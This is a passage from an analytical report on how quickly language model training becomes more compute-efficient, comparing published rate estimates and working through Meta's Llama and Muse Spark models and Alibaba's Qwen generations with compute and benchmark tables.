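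The method measures how soon after someone builds a model with a certain ability someone else can match it with much less compute. A single developer's progress is probably slower, because the trend line usually begins and ends with different developers. It starts with the first to reach that level, perhaps by using a great deal of compute, and ends with the one that used the least. In an extreme case that Ho and colleagues mention, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. But the two companies had different recipes all along, and OpenAI didn't become five times more efficient in that month.

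Errors in the compute figures also raise the estimated catch-up rate. If an outsider's estimate for a model is much too low, the model will probably look like a record and so help set the trend. An estimate that is much too high usually has no effect, unless the model was the first to reach its level. Leaving out compute from distillation also raises the estimated rate.

### Falling prices and shrinking models

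*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) held benchmark scores fixed but measured the price of running a model instead of the compute used to train it. It used data from April 2024 to late 2025, concentrated on models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, and found that the price of reaching a given score fell by 5x to 10x a year. To isolate algorithmic progress, it then looked only at open-weight models. Anyone can host these, so they should sell for close to what they cost to run. After dividing by the fall in hardware prices, the paper estimated algorithmic progress at about 3x a year.

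This 3x is close to the historical rate for training, but partly by coincidence. Over-training reduces the compute needed to run a model but not the compute needed to train it, and the same is true of distillation if the larger model's compute is counted. Price declines also varied with ability. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the price of reaching the lowest range of scores fell 1.7x a year, while the price of reaching the highest range fell 31x a year, before any correction for hardware.

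Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, attributes most of the fall in running costs to distillation. As the largest models improve, developers can distil them into small models that perform as well as earlier large ones. A commenter objected that distillation should bring a single jump, after which small models would improve only as fast as large ones. Byrnes replied that a better large model lets developers make a smaller copy with the same scores, so the price of a given score can keep falling. If so, the price trend depends on continued investment in large models and is weak evidence about training efficiency.

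Byrnes also questions a guess of about 4x a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He suspects the figure includes engineering that only keeps up with new hardware. For example, a developer might use 60% of its chips' theoretical speed, buy more chips, drop to 40% because of communication delays, and then get back to 60%. It could call the recovery a 1.5x improvement, even though its models would need as many operations as before.

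The densing law also holds benchmark performance fixed, but it measures parameters instead of compute. The number of parameters needed halves about every 3.3 months, which is roughly a 12-fold reduction a year. If a developer trained a model with a twelfth of the parameters on the same amount of text, compute would also fall by a factor of 12. If it used four times as much text to make up for the smaller size, compute would fall by only a factor of 3. The yearly reduction in parameters is therefore an upper limit on the reduction in compute whenever smaller models are trained on more text, as they usually have been.

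### Gains that grow with scale

A single yearly rate for training also assumes that a better training method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models (up to 29 million parameters) with older and newer methods. Most of the changes they tested saved a similar proportion at every scale, and together those changes reduced compute by less than 10x.

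By contrast, the saving from moving to the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, grew as the target loss became more demanding. A modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM, the type of network it replaced, to reach one level of loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which the paper takes as a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the extrapolated saving from the first Transformers alone is 352x. Correcting the balance between model size and data, as the Chinchilla work did, contributes a further factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a saving of about 3,360x between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1x a year. The corresponding total from the 2024 study of language-modelling loss is 22,000x.

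If gains depend on scale, the measured rate also depends on which older method serves as the reference. Suppose developers train ever-larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, because the Transformer's advantage widens as compute increases, but it doesn't grow relative to ordinary dense Transformers, since they are always about twice as efficient as those. The Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Mistral and Olmo models are all Transformers released after the Chinchilla paper, so much of the historical rate could be correct for its period and still not apply to them.

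Byrnes uses a thought experiment to make the same objection to the historical estimate. In it, developers adopt the Transformer in 2018 and then change nothing except the amount of compute until 2025, while the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold. Measured against LSTMs, efficiency would appear to improve by about 39% a year, even though nobody had improved an algorithm. He guesses that improvements to the core training method since 2018, excluding the Transformer, the Chinchilla correction and better data, add up to less than 10x, or about 30% a year. He notes that he isn't an expert and wrote the essay quickly.

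Byrnes makes a rough check using nanochat, a small open model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs $73 to train, against about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. Byrnes suggests that this 600x saving could consist of 6x from cheaper hardware, 2.5x from faster execution, 5x from better training methods and 8x from better data. Only the last two reduce the number of operations needed. Together they account for a 40x reduction, or 1.7x a year. The breakdown is a guess, but the 600x total limits how fast progress can have been for models of this size.

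Several replies weaken the case for such low rates. One commenter listed many techniques from DeepSeek and Kimi models that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, including an optimiser called Muon, which the commenter says gives a saving of about 2x by itself. A co-author replied that the paper only covered the period up to mid-2023. So it can't show that progress has been slow since then. Another commenter pointed out that the historical data include models of different sizes from the same period, so a statistical method should in principle be able to separate scale from time. In practice, scale and time are so closely correlated that the results are noisy.

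Responding in the Epoch AI essay, Ho accepts that gains which grow with scale probably explain part of the measured rate. But he objects to how far the paper extrapolates. An earlier version used experiments of at most 10^18 FLOP to draw conclusions about 10^23 FLOP. He also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by an advantage that only appears at larger scale.

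### The part played by data

Ho and Byrnes both draw on Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), which argues that developers have replaced raw web text with material chosen or written for the tasks they care about. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 still contains much more information than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008 and the history of internet spam, but nobody tests for that. If he is right, part of the measured gain comes from no longer using compute on such material.

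This also helps explain why loss and benchmarks give different rates. Selecting text that teaches mathematics can greatly raise a model's mathematics score while hardly improving its predictions of Wikipedia. It is hard to say how much data contributes. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison, at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, in which most older web datasets differed in efficiency by no more than a factor of 3, although the creators of one newer dataset claimed a 10x gain.

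Developers can also keep their data secret more easily than their architectures. In the discussion of Byrnes's essay, a commenter pointed out that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched the HellaSwag scores of Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, both from 2023, with about a tenth of the compute. Byrnes replied that better data could explain this, since Gopher's training data included about 2.1 terabytes of books and the dataset used for the other two included about 0.1. Whatever the cause, the older model's 10x advantage is larger than the gain from two years of progress at the historical rate.

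After weighing most of this evidence, Ho puts the current rate at around 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x, counting all training compute, including post-training. He is unsure of this estimate. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released nearly six years earlier, which he finds hard to reconcile with how similar the two designs are. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists the organisation's work on the subject up to September 2026, but none of the summaries after Ho's February essay gives a newer yearly rate.

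### From a yearly rate to one generation

Yearly rates compound, so a rate of r a year becomes

r^(m/12)

over a gap of m months. Nine months separate Llama 2 (July 2023) from Llama 3 (April 2024), and the table uses that gap.

| Estimate | What falls over time | Models counted | Yearly rate (interval) | Over nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, on scale | Training compute for a given loss | Extrapolated from small experiments, 2012–2023 | 2.1x | 1.7x |
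| Ho and colleagues, on loss | Training compute for a given loss | 231 models, 2012–2023 | 2.7x (1.8x to 5.3x) | 2.1x |
| Gundlach and colleagues, on price | Price of a given score, after removing hardware gains | Open-weight models with the best prices, 2024–2025 | About 3x | 2.3x |
| Ho and colleagues, on benchmarks | Training compute for a given capability | Most capable models, without distilled ones | 6x (1x to 50x) | 3.8x |
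| Densing law | Parameters for a given performance | Best open base models for their size | 12x | 6.6x |
| MIRI | Training compute for a given index score | Cheapest models to reach each level, 2023–2025 | 16x to 60x | 8x to 22x |

The assumed rate of progress strongly affects a forecast. Suppose an old curve with Llama 2's MMLU slope, 0.95 log-odds per tenfold increase in compute, predicts 70% for a new model. After nine months of progress, the corrected forecast is 77% at a rate of 3x a year, 80% at 6x and 89% at 60x.

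The expected multiplier also depends on the time between models. At 6x a year, a developer that keeps pace with the field should show a multiplier of 2.1 after five months and nearly 15 after eighteen. Release dates are only a rough guide to this time, because a developer may release a model months after training ends.

### The right rate for a single developer

A fair comparison for one developer would hold benchmark performance fixed, count training FLOP and use only recent Transformers. It would also follow the same developers over time instead of switching to whichever model was most efficient. None of these estimates meets all four conditions. Those based on price and parameters don't measure training FLOP. MIRI's catch-up rate has the wrong starting point, although it is a reasonable upper limit for a small model that benefits from other developers' work.

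The best available figure for finished models, including post-training, is probably 6x a year. It is estimated from benchmark scores and training compute, with slopes taken from individual generations. The rate should be lower for base models, because some of the gain in finished models comes from post-training. A large part of that post-training gain comes from the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this move was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

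About 3x a year seems reasonable for base models. It is close to the historical rate for pretraining and to the 2.7x and 3.5x from fitting one slope to all models. Ho's essay also compares the MMLU scores of GPT-3 and OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, which used about the same training compute, and gets 2x to 5x a year. Together, these figures make 3x easier to defend than 1x or 20x, though they aren't independent confirmations of one number, since they measure different things and some have known biases in opposite directions. The 809-model study by MIT researchers puts the progress shared by all developers at 7.5x over its whole sample, well below what MIRI's median implies for a single year.

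Over nine months, then, a developer that keeps pace with the field should show a multiplier of about 2.3 between base models and 3.8 between finished ones. Plausible outer limits of 2x and 10x a year give nine-month multipliers of 1.7 and 5.6. A multiplier near 1 would mean that the developer had fallen behind. A developer could show a much larger multiplier without discovering anything new. If it started ten times less efficient than its rivals and caught up in one generation by adopting what they already knew, its multiplier between base models would be about 23.

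These benchmarks are rough, because chance alone could produce a multiplier of 1.5 from a single pair of models. Measured multipliers of 2 and 3.5 are both compatible with ordinary progress over nine months. Comparing two generations can reveal that a developer has stalled or leapt ahead, but it can't reliably distinguish improvement of 3x a year from 5x.

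## Llama 1 to Llama 4, and Meta's change to Muse Spark

Meta published enough about Llama 1, 2 and 3 for outsiders to calculate how its compute efficiency changed. For Llama 4 and its successor, Muse Spark, outsiders have to rely much more on Meta's own claims.

The table takes its Llama 1 figures from *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), its Llama 2 figures from Touvron and colleagues, and its Llama 3 figures from Meta's model card. The compute column uses the 6ND rule.

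| Model | Released | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU, base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | February 2023 | 6.7B | 1.0T | 4.0 × 10^22 | 35.1% |
| Llama 1 13B | February 2023 | 13.0B | 1.0T | 7.8 × 10^22 | 46.9% |
| Llama 1 33B | February 2023 | 32.5B | 1.4T | 2.7 × 10^23 | 57.8% |
| Llama 1 65B | February 2023 | 65.2B | 1.4T | 5.5 × 10^23 | 63.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | July 2023 | 7B | 2.0T | 8.4 × 10^22 | 45.3% |
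| Llama 2 13B | July 2023 | 13B | 2.0T | 1.6 × 10^23 | 54.8% |
| Llama 2 34B | Not released | 34B | 2.0T | 4.1 × 10^23 | 62.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 70B | 2.0T | 8.4 × 10^23 | 68.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 8B | 15T | 7.2 × 10^23 | 66.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 70B | 15T | 6.3 × 10^24 | 79.5% |

Meta also reported the GPU-hours for each run, which gives a rough check on the compute column. Dividing compute by GPU-hours gives 109 to 160 trillion operations per second per chip for the eight Llama 1 and Llama 2 models. That is about a third to a half of the peak speed of the A100 chips Meta used. This is normal for large training runs, so the parameter and token counts are probably about right.

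### From Llama 1 to Llama 2

Llama 2 came out about five months after Llama 1. Meta cleaned its data more thoroughly, changed the mix of sources and trained on more text, but kept most of the architecture and training settings.

Compute efficiency barely changed from Llama 1 to Llama 2. On MMLU, Llama 1's curve rises by 0.98 log-odds per tenfold increase in compute and Llama 2's by 0.95. Because these slopes are so similar, a single multiplier of about 1.1 describes the gap between the curves. Correcting for over-training raises the multiplier to 1.2 with the original Chinchilla coefficients and 1.4 with the refitted ones, because Meta trained Llama 2's smallest models on twice as much text as their Llama 1 counterparts. At 3x a year, the rate suggested earlier for base models, five months of progress would give 1.6. Llama 2 may therefore have improved slightly less than the field, but the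 difference is well within the noise.

Results on mathematics and code are similar. Extending Llama 1's lines to the compute of Llama 2 70B gives these forecasts:

| Benchmark | Forecast from Llama 1 | Llama 2 70B | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.5% | 68.9% | 1.1 |
| GSM8K (school-level word problems) | 58.7% | 56.8% | 0.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 28.1% | 29.9% | 1.3 |

The HumanEval difference is three problems out of 164. Assuming zero drift would have been accurate to within two percentage points on all three tests. But this was an easy case, since Llama 2 70B used only 1.5 times as much compute as Llama 1 65B and had a very similar design.

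### Llama 3 8B against Llama 2 70B

Meta released Llama 3 nine months later, with much larger changes. It trained the model on over seven times as much text and used a new tokenizer. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that about 17% of the training tokens were code and 25% were mathematics and reasoning. In Llama 1, text from the code-hosting site GitHub made up 4.5% of the training mix.

Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 70B took similar amounts of compute to train, which makes them the natural pair to compare. On Meta's model card, for which Meta tested both generations with the same software, the 8B base model scores 66.6% on MMLU and the 70B one 69.7%. The older model also leads on nine of the other ten benchmarks on the card, all except BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, where the 8B model leads by 75.7% to 73.1%. Without any correction, Meta got slightly less performance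 per FLOP from the newer model, although it is almost nine times smaller and so takes much less compute to run.

When Meta (2024) launched Llama 3, it estimated that the compute-optimal amount of training text for an 8-billion-parameter model was about 200 billion tokens. It found that the model kept improving up to 15 trillion tokens, and acknowledged that a larger model could match it with less training compute.

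*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports scaling experiments that put the optimum for the flagship's compute budget at 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. In those experiments, the optimal number of tokens grows as compute to the power 0.53. Scaling down to the 8B model's budget suggests an optimum of about 59 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, which is close to the design of Llama 2 70B. A fair test of the two recipes would compare Llama 2 70B with a Llama 3 model that has about that many parameters and training tokens, but Meta never released one.

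The over-training correction substitutes for this missing model. The next table shows the corrected multipliers for both Llama 3 models on six benchmarks from the model card, using the refitted coefficients. For each benchmark, the multipliers are calculated from a line through Llama 2's three released base models.

| Benchmark | Llama 3 8B, uncorrected | Llama 3 8B, corrected | Llama 3 70B, uncorrected | Llama 3 70B, corrected |
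|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 4.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 0.8 | 3.7 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.6 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| AGIEval (exam questions) | 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| TriviaQA (general-knowledge facts) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

For the 8B model, the corrected multipliers have a median of about 2.4, close to the 2.3 that nine months of progress at 3x a year would give. Llama 3 8B is consistent with Meta having kept pace with the field, but only if the refitted coefficients are about right, because the original coefficients roughly halve the MMLU figure.

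TriviaQA is the only benchmark on which the 8B model's corrected multiplier is below 1. It mainly tests factual recall, and the formula may exaggerate what a small model loses or gains from extra text on such a test. Still, the result fits the earlier evidence that models of a given size have hardly improved at recalling facts.

### Mathematics and code

The Llama 3 8B base model scores 38.4% on HumanEval, compared with 29.9% for Llama 2 70B. Using Llama 1's HumanEval slope of 0.83 log-odds per tenfold increase in compute, the multiplier is 3.3 before any correction for over-training and about 20 after it. Both figures are weak evidence, because the scores differ by only 14 problems and the slope comes from an older generation. But an efficiency gain makes sense, because Llama 3's training data contained much more code than Llama 2's.

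The largest gaps are between the tuned models:

| Benchmark | Llama 3 8B, tuned | Llama 2 70B, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.4% | 52.9% |
| HumanEval | 62.2% | 25.6% |
| GSM8K | 79.6% | 57.5% |
| MATH (competition-style problems) | 30.0% | 11.6% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 34.2% | 21.0% |

Converting the tuned HumanEval scores in the same way gives an uncorrected multiplier of about 90. This can't be a gain in pretraining efficiency, because the base models differ by a factor of only about 3 on the same test. Most of it must come from better post-training, or from Llama 2's post-training being poorly suited to these tests. The tuned Llama 2 70B scores 17 points lower than its base model on MMLU and 4 points lower on HumanEval. Meta tuned it mainly for dialogue, and conversational answers may also be harder for the test software to mark.

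Meta's efficiency therefore appears to have risen sharply when only tuned models are compared, but not to have changed when only base models are compared on general knowledge. Base models are the better guide for forecasts from pretraining compute. But most people want to know what a finished model can do, and a large part of Llama 3's improvement came from post-training, which barely shows up in the compute figures.

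Meta also claimed that Llama 3's training was about three times as efficient as Llama 2's. The claim refers to keeping chips running and recovering quickly from faults, not to performance per FLOP.

### A gain that shrinks with scale

The Llama 3 70B results are harder to explain. After correction, the model's multiplier is 1.0 or lower on five of the six benchmarks. Llama 2's uncorrected line predicts 85% on MMLU at Llama 3 70B's compute, but the model scored 79.5%. Adding nine months of field-wide progress at 3x a year would have raised the forecast to 89%.

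One possible explanation is that the straight line fails outside the range of the Llama 2 models. Even after correction for over-training, the 70B model used 4.4 times as much compute as the largest Llama 2 model. If scores rise more slowly at the upper end, a model trained with Llama 2's recipe would also fall below the line. The 8B model avoids this problem because its corrected compute is well within Llama 2's range. But its multiplier depends on a much larger correction for over-training, and if that correction is too big, the model's apparent gain is too.

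The other possibility is that Llama 3's curve really is flatter. Its slope on MMLU is 0.71 log-odds per tenfold increase in compute, compared with 0.99 for Llama 2 on the same model card. Correcting for over-training makes the difference larger (0.46 against 0.79). Ho and colleagues also found a shallow slope for Llama 3.1. But Llama 3's slope is uncertain because it comes from only two models, and their training data weren't identical. The 8B model's data ends in March 2023 and the 70B model's in December 2023.

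Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024. It included new versions of both models and a flagship with 405 billion parameters, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives scores for the tuned models, which rise much more slowly with compute between the two largest. From 8B to 70B, MMLU rises from 69.4% to 83.6%, a slope of 0.86 log-odds per tenfold increase in compute. From 70B to 405B, it rises to 87.3%, a slope of only 0.38. The slope on MATH also halves, from 0.72 to 0.36, even though the flagship still got a quarter of those problems wrong.

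Some of this flattening comes from the way Meta trained the smaller models. The Llama Team used the flagship to improve them during post-training, which raised the left end of the curve. Late changes to the data can also affect small and large models very differently. In one experiment, the team added the training problems from GSM8K and MATH at the end of pretraining, while lowering the learning rate to zero. This improved the 8B model's results by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH but made almost no difference to the 405B model. The team kept such problems out of the data for the released models. A developer could raise its small models' scores in ways like these without improving its largest model, and extrapolating from the small models would then overestimate the largest model's performance.

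### Llama 4 and its teacher

For Llama 3, the team had chosen a dense model over a mixture of experts because it expected training to be more stable. Llama 4, which Meta launched in April 2025, made the switch. The comparison in compute is striking:

| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405B | 405B | 15.6T | 3.8 × 10^25 |
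| Llama 4 Scout | 17B | 109B | About 40T | 4.1 × 10^24 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17B | 400B | About 22T | 2.2 × 10^24 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 288B | Nearly 2,000B | Undisclosed | Unknown |

Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* and *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a compilation of the published specifications, all give the same token counts for Scout and Maverick. All three rely on Meta's documentation, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The 7.38 million GPU-hours that Microsoft lists for pretraining work out to 238 trillion operations per second per chip, a little below the 273 trillion for Llama 3 70B on the same type of chip, so the figures are at least consistent with each other.

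Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes Scout as more powerful than every earlier Llama model. Taken literally, that includes Llama 3.1 405B, which used over nine times as much compute as Scout. A multiplier of 9 in eight and a half months would be well above the 3.5 that finished models should show if compute efficiency improves 6x a year, and above the 5 expected at 10x a year. Maverick used about half as much compute as Scout, so its multiplier would be at least 17 if it also beat Llama 3.1 405B.

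But *Meta releases Llama 4 models, claiming superior performance*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, reported that Meta distilled Scout and Maverick from Behemoth, a much larger model that it hadn't yet released. *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, also from DeepLearning.AI, gives Behemoth's size and notes that Meta didn't disclose the details of the distillation.

Behemoth could easily have taken more compute than its two student models combined. If Meta trained it on 22 trillion tokens, as many as Maverick, it took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as Llama 3.1 405B. At the 400 trillion operations per second per GPU that Meta achieved for that model, the run would have taken about 26 million GPU-hours, so the 7.38 million listed for Llama 4 can't include it. Counting all three models would raise the total to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP and lower the multiplier to slightly below 1.

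Behemoth's true token count could be lower, and a teacher model's training compute can be divided among many students. But if all of that compute counts towards Scout, Behemoth would have had to see fewer than 4 trillion tokens for Scout to beat a field improving at 6x a year. Llama 4's efficiency probably did rise somewhat, since a mixture of experts usually needs less compute than a dense model for the same performance. But most of the apparent ninefold gain could come from compute that the usual count leaves out.

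Llama 4 is also a poor basis for predicting anything else. Meta compared Scout with small models such as Google's Gemma 3, and Maverick with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which implies that Maverick is stronger, yet Maverick used less compute. A curve of performance against compute through the two models would slope downwards, because they differ in total parameters and perhaps in how much they learned from Behemoth. The training tokens also include images, so it is unclear how much of the compute went into the abilities that text benchmarks measure.

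Some people also distrusted the launch benchmarks. Meta had promoted Maverick's high ranking on LMArena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers. However, the ranked model was an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the one people could download. Because the episode concerns post-training and presentation, it provides little evidence of how well the pretraining worked, but it is a good reason not to treat Meta's phrase "more powerful" as a measurement.

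### The Muse Spark claim

On 8 April 2026, a year after Llama 4, Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) says that over nine months the company rebuilt its pretraining with a new architecture, new optimisation methods and new data. Meta claims that the new recipe reaches the same capabilities as Llama 4 Maverick "with over an order of magnitude less compute".

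Meta measured this by training a series of small models with the new recipe, fitting a scaling law to them, and calculating how much compute the recipe would need to reach a given level of performance. It then compared that amount with the compute needed by Maverick and by other available base models, and reported that the new recipe was also far more efficient than the other models. This measures a compute multiplier as this report uses the term, and it is in some ways better than any measurement outsiders can make. Meta could hold the recipe fixed and vary only the scale, and it compared pretraining with pretraining, so better post-training shouldn't affect the result.

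A developer keeping pace with the field would improve the compute efficiency of its base models by a factor of about 3 in one year, or plausibly between 2 and 10. Meta claims a factor of more than 10, which is at or beyond the top of that range. Catching up could explain this if Llama 4's recipe was about 3.3 times less efficient than its rivals'. But Meta also claims to be ahead of the leading base models, which would mean that it overtook at least the developers that publish their base models.

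Maverick took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so the claim means that the new recipe could match it with less than 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, only about 40% more than Meta used to train Llama 2 13B in 2023. This claim also doesn't fit well with the claims about Llama 4. If Maverick is at least as good as Llama 3.1 405B, together they mean that Meta cut the compute needed for that level of performance by a factor of 170 in less than 21 months, or about 20x a year. This is twice the upper limit suggested earlier for a developer that only keeps pace. Leaving out Behemoth's compute makes Llama 4 look more efficient than it was, which would explain much of the discrepancy. If so, the improvement from Llama 4 to Muse Spark could be real, while most of the apparent improvement from Llama 3.1 to Llama 4 came from not counting that compute.

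The main technical doubt is about extrapolation, because Meta didn't say how large its small models were. If they stopped at 10^22 FLOP, as the Llama 3 scaling experiments did, Meta would have had to extrapolate the fitted law by a factor of about 20 to reach Maverick's level. Overestimating the slope by 10% would then make the new recipe look about 1.4 times as efficient as it is. That error would weaken the claim but not overturn it. Meta's forecast for Llama 3 also held up well over a far longer extrapolation, although an earlier team made it with a different recipe.

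The choice of tests could matter more, and the announcement doesn't say which ones defined "the same capabilities". In the Llama 3 results, the corrected multiplier for one pair of base models was about 20 for code and below 1 for trivia. A recipe with data selected for reasoning and programming might well show a tenfold gain on those and a small one elsewhere. It is also unclear whether the small models were trained on text written by other models, whose compute wouldn't appear in the comparison.

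Outsiders cannot repeat the measurement. *Life After Llama*, another DeepLearning.AI article, lists Muse Spark's parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed, so outsiders cannot estimate its total compute either. The article reports that the model ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which confirms that it was competitive. But the index tests models after post-training, and a good score could come from an efficient recipe or from a lot of compute. Press reports such as Fortune (2026) attributed the efficiency claim to Meta and included no independent test of it.

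Meta's next open model doesn't help much either. Hugging Face, which hosts the model, describes it in *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) as a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse and released on 10 August. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it scored five points higher than Google's Gemma 4 31B on its index and about the same as Kimi K2.5, which has 33 times as many total parameters. That is impressive efficiency per parameter, but according to Verdict, Meta used distillation even during pretraining, training Muse Glimmer to match the probabilities that Muse Spark gave to each possible next token. The usual remedy, comparing base models, therefore doesn't work here because the base model was also distilled.

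Muse Spark 1.2 may provide a better test. Meta has announced open weights for it, as Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* reported in August. The weights would reveal the number of parameters, but outsiders would also need the number of training tokens, and ideally a base model, to calculate how much performance Meta now gets from its compute.

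## Qwen: smaller models, more data and a change of architecture

Alibaba published its training token counts through five generations of Qwen, so outsiders can follow its compute efficiency for longer than Meta's. Qwen's token counts are also easier to compare across generations than Llama's, because Alibaba used essentially the same tokenizer from the first Qwen to Qwen3. A trillion tokens therefore represents roughly the same amount of text throughout.

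*Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives token counts for each size in the first generation. The Qwen team's launch post for Qwen1.5 gives none, but *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) later gave a figure of 3 trillion tokens for that generation. In the table, every size of Qwen2.5 is assumed to have been trained on the full 18 trillion tokens. The Qwen2.5 scores come from *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025), for which the team tested Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 with the same software. All the models in the table are dense base models.

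| Model | Released | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | August 2023 | 2.4T | 1.0 × 10^23 | 58.2% | 11.6% |
| Qwen 14B | September 2023 | 3.0T | 2.5 × 10^23 | 66.3% | 24.8% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | February 2024 | 3T | 1.3 × 10^23 | 61.0% | 20.3% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | February 2024 | 3T | 1.3 × 10^24 | 77.5% | 34.1% |
| Qwen2 7B | June 2024 | 7T | 2.9 × 10^23 | 70.3% | 44.2% |
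| Qwen2 72B | June 2024 | 7T | 3.0 × 10^24 | 84.2% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | September 2024 | 18T | 7.6 × 10^23 | 74.2% | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | September 2024 | 18T | 7.8 × 10^24 | 86.1% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | April 2025 | 36T | 1.7 × 10^24 | 76.9% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | April 2025 | 36T | 6.9 × 10^24 | 83.6% | 61.6% |

MMLU and MATH are the safest benchmarks to follow across these reports because Alibaba used the same number of solved examples each time, five for MMLU and four for MATH. For GSM8K it used eight, then five, then four. Programming scores are even harder to compare. The same model, Qwen1.5 72B, scored 53.4% on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, in its launch post and 66.9% in the Qwen2 report five months later. Comparisons with other developers also need checking. Five of the eight scores that the Qwen1.5 post lists for Llama 2 70B are identical to those Bai and colleagues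 gave for Llama 1 65B, which looks like a copying error.

### Half the size, twice the text

*Qwen3 Technical Report* describes its 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B and 32B base models as comparable to the 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B models of Qwen2.5, respectively. Each newer model is roughly half the size of the older one. But Alibaba also doubled the training text, so the two models in each pair took almost the same compute to train.

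| Qwen3 model | Qwen2.5 model | Compute, newer and older (FLOP) | MMLU, newer and older | MATH, newer and older | Benchmarks on which the newer model leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 3B | 3.7 and 3.2 × 10^23 | 62.6% and 65.6% | 43.5% and 42.6% | 8 of 15 |
| 4B | 7B | 8.6 and 7.6 × 10^23 | 73.0% and 74.2% | 54.1% and 49.8% | 14 of 15 |
| 8B | 14B | 1.7 and 1.5 × 10^24 | 76.9% and 79.7% | 60.8% and 55.6% | 10 of 15 |
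| 14B | 32B | 3.0 and 3.5 × 10^24 | 81.1% and 83.3% | 62.0% and 57.7% | 8 of 15 |
| 32B | 72B | 6.9 and 7.8 × 10^24 | 83.6% and 86.1% | 61.6% and 62.1% | 10 of 15 |

If each pair is matched, the multipliers lie between 0.88 and 1.14. Performance per parameter roughly doubled in seven months, while performance per FLOP hardly changed.

The pairs aren't matched equally well on every subject, though. In all five, the older model leads on MMLU, while the newer one leads on MMLU-Pro, which requires more reasoning, and on both of the broader programming tests. The difference probably comes from the training data, since the dense architecture changed very little. Alibaba trained every Qwen3 model on about 30 trillion tokens of general text, then on about 5 trillion more with a higher proportion of science, code, reasoning and synthetic material.

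### What the over-training correction recovers

These small models are extremely over-trained. Qwen3 1.7B was trained on about 21,000 tokens per parameter, compared with 6,000 for Qwen2.5 3B and about 20 in the usual rule of thumb. Replacing actual compute with its compute-optimal equivalent, while still treating the scores as equal, raises the multipliers for the five pairs to between 2.1 and 2.9 with the refitted Chinchilla coefficients, or between 1.7 and 2.2 with the original ones. A developer that kept pace with a field improving at 3x a year would have a multiplier of 1.9 over the same seven months. With either set of coefficients, the corrected multipliers therefore indicate ordinary progress rather than the apparent standstill.

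This is because the formula predicts very little benefit from Alibaba's extra text. For Qwen3 4B, the size term is 0.221 and the data term only 0.023, so even unlimited text would lower the reducible part of the loss by less than 10%. If a 4-billion-parameter model matches one with 7 billion, the formula implies that the recipe improved.

That inference depends on the formula's accuracy, and Qwen3 was trained on 72 times as many tokens as the longest run used to fit it. If extra text helps more at that scale than the formula predicts, the correction overstates the gain in efficiency.

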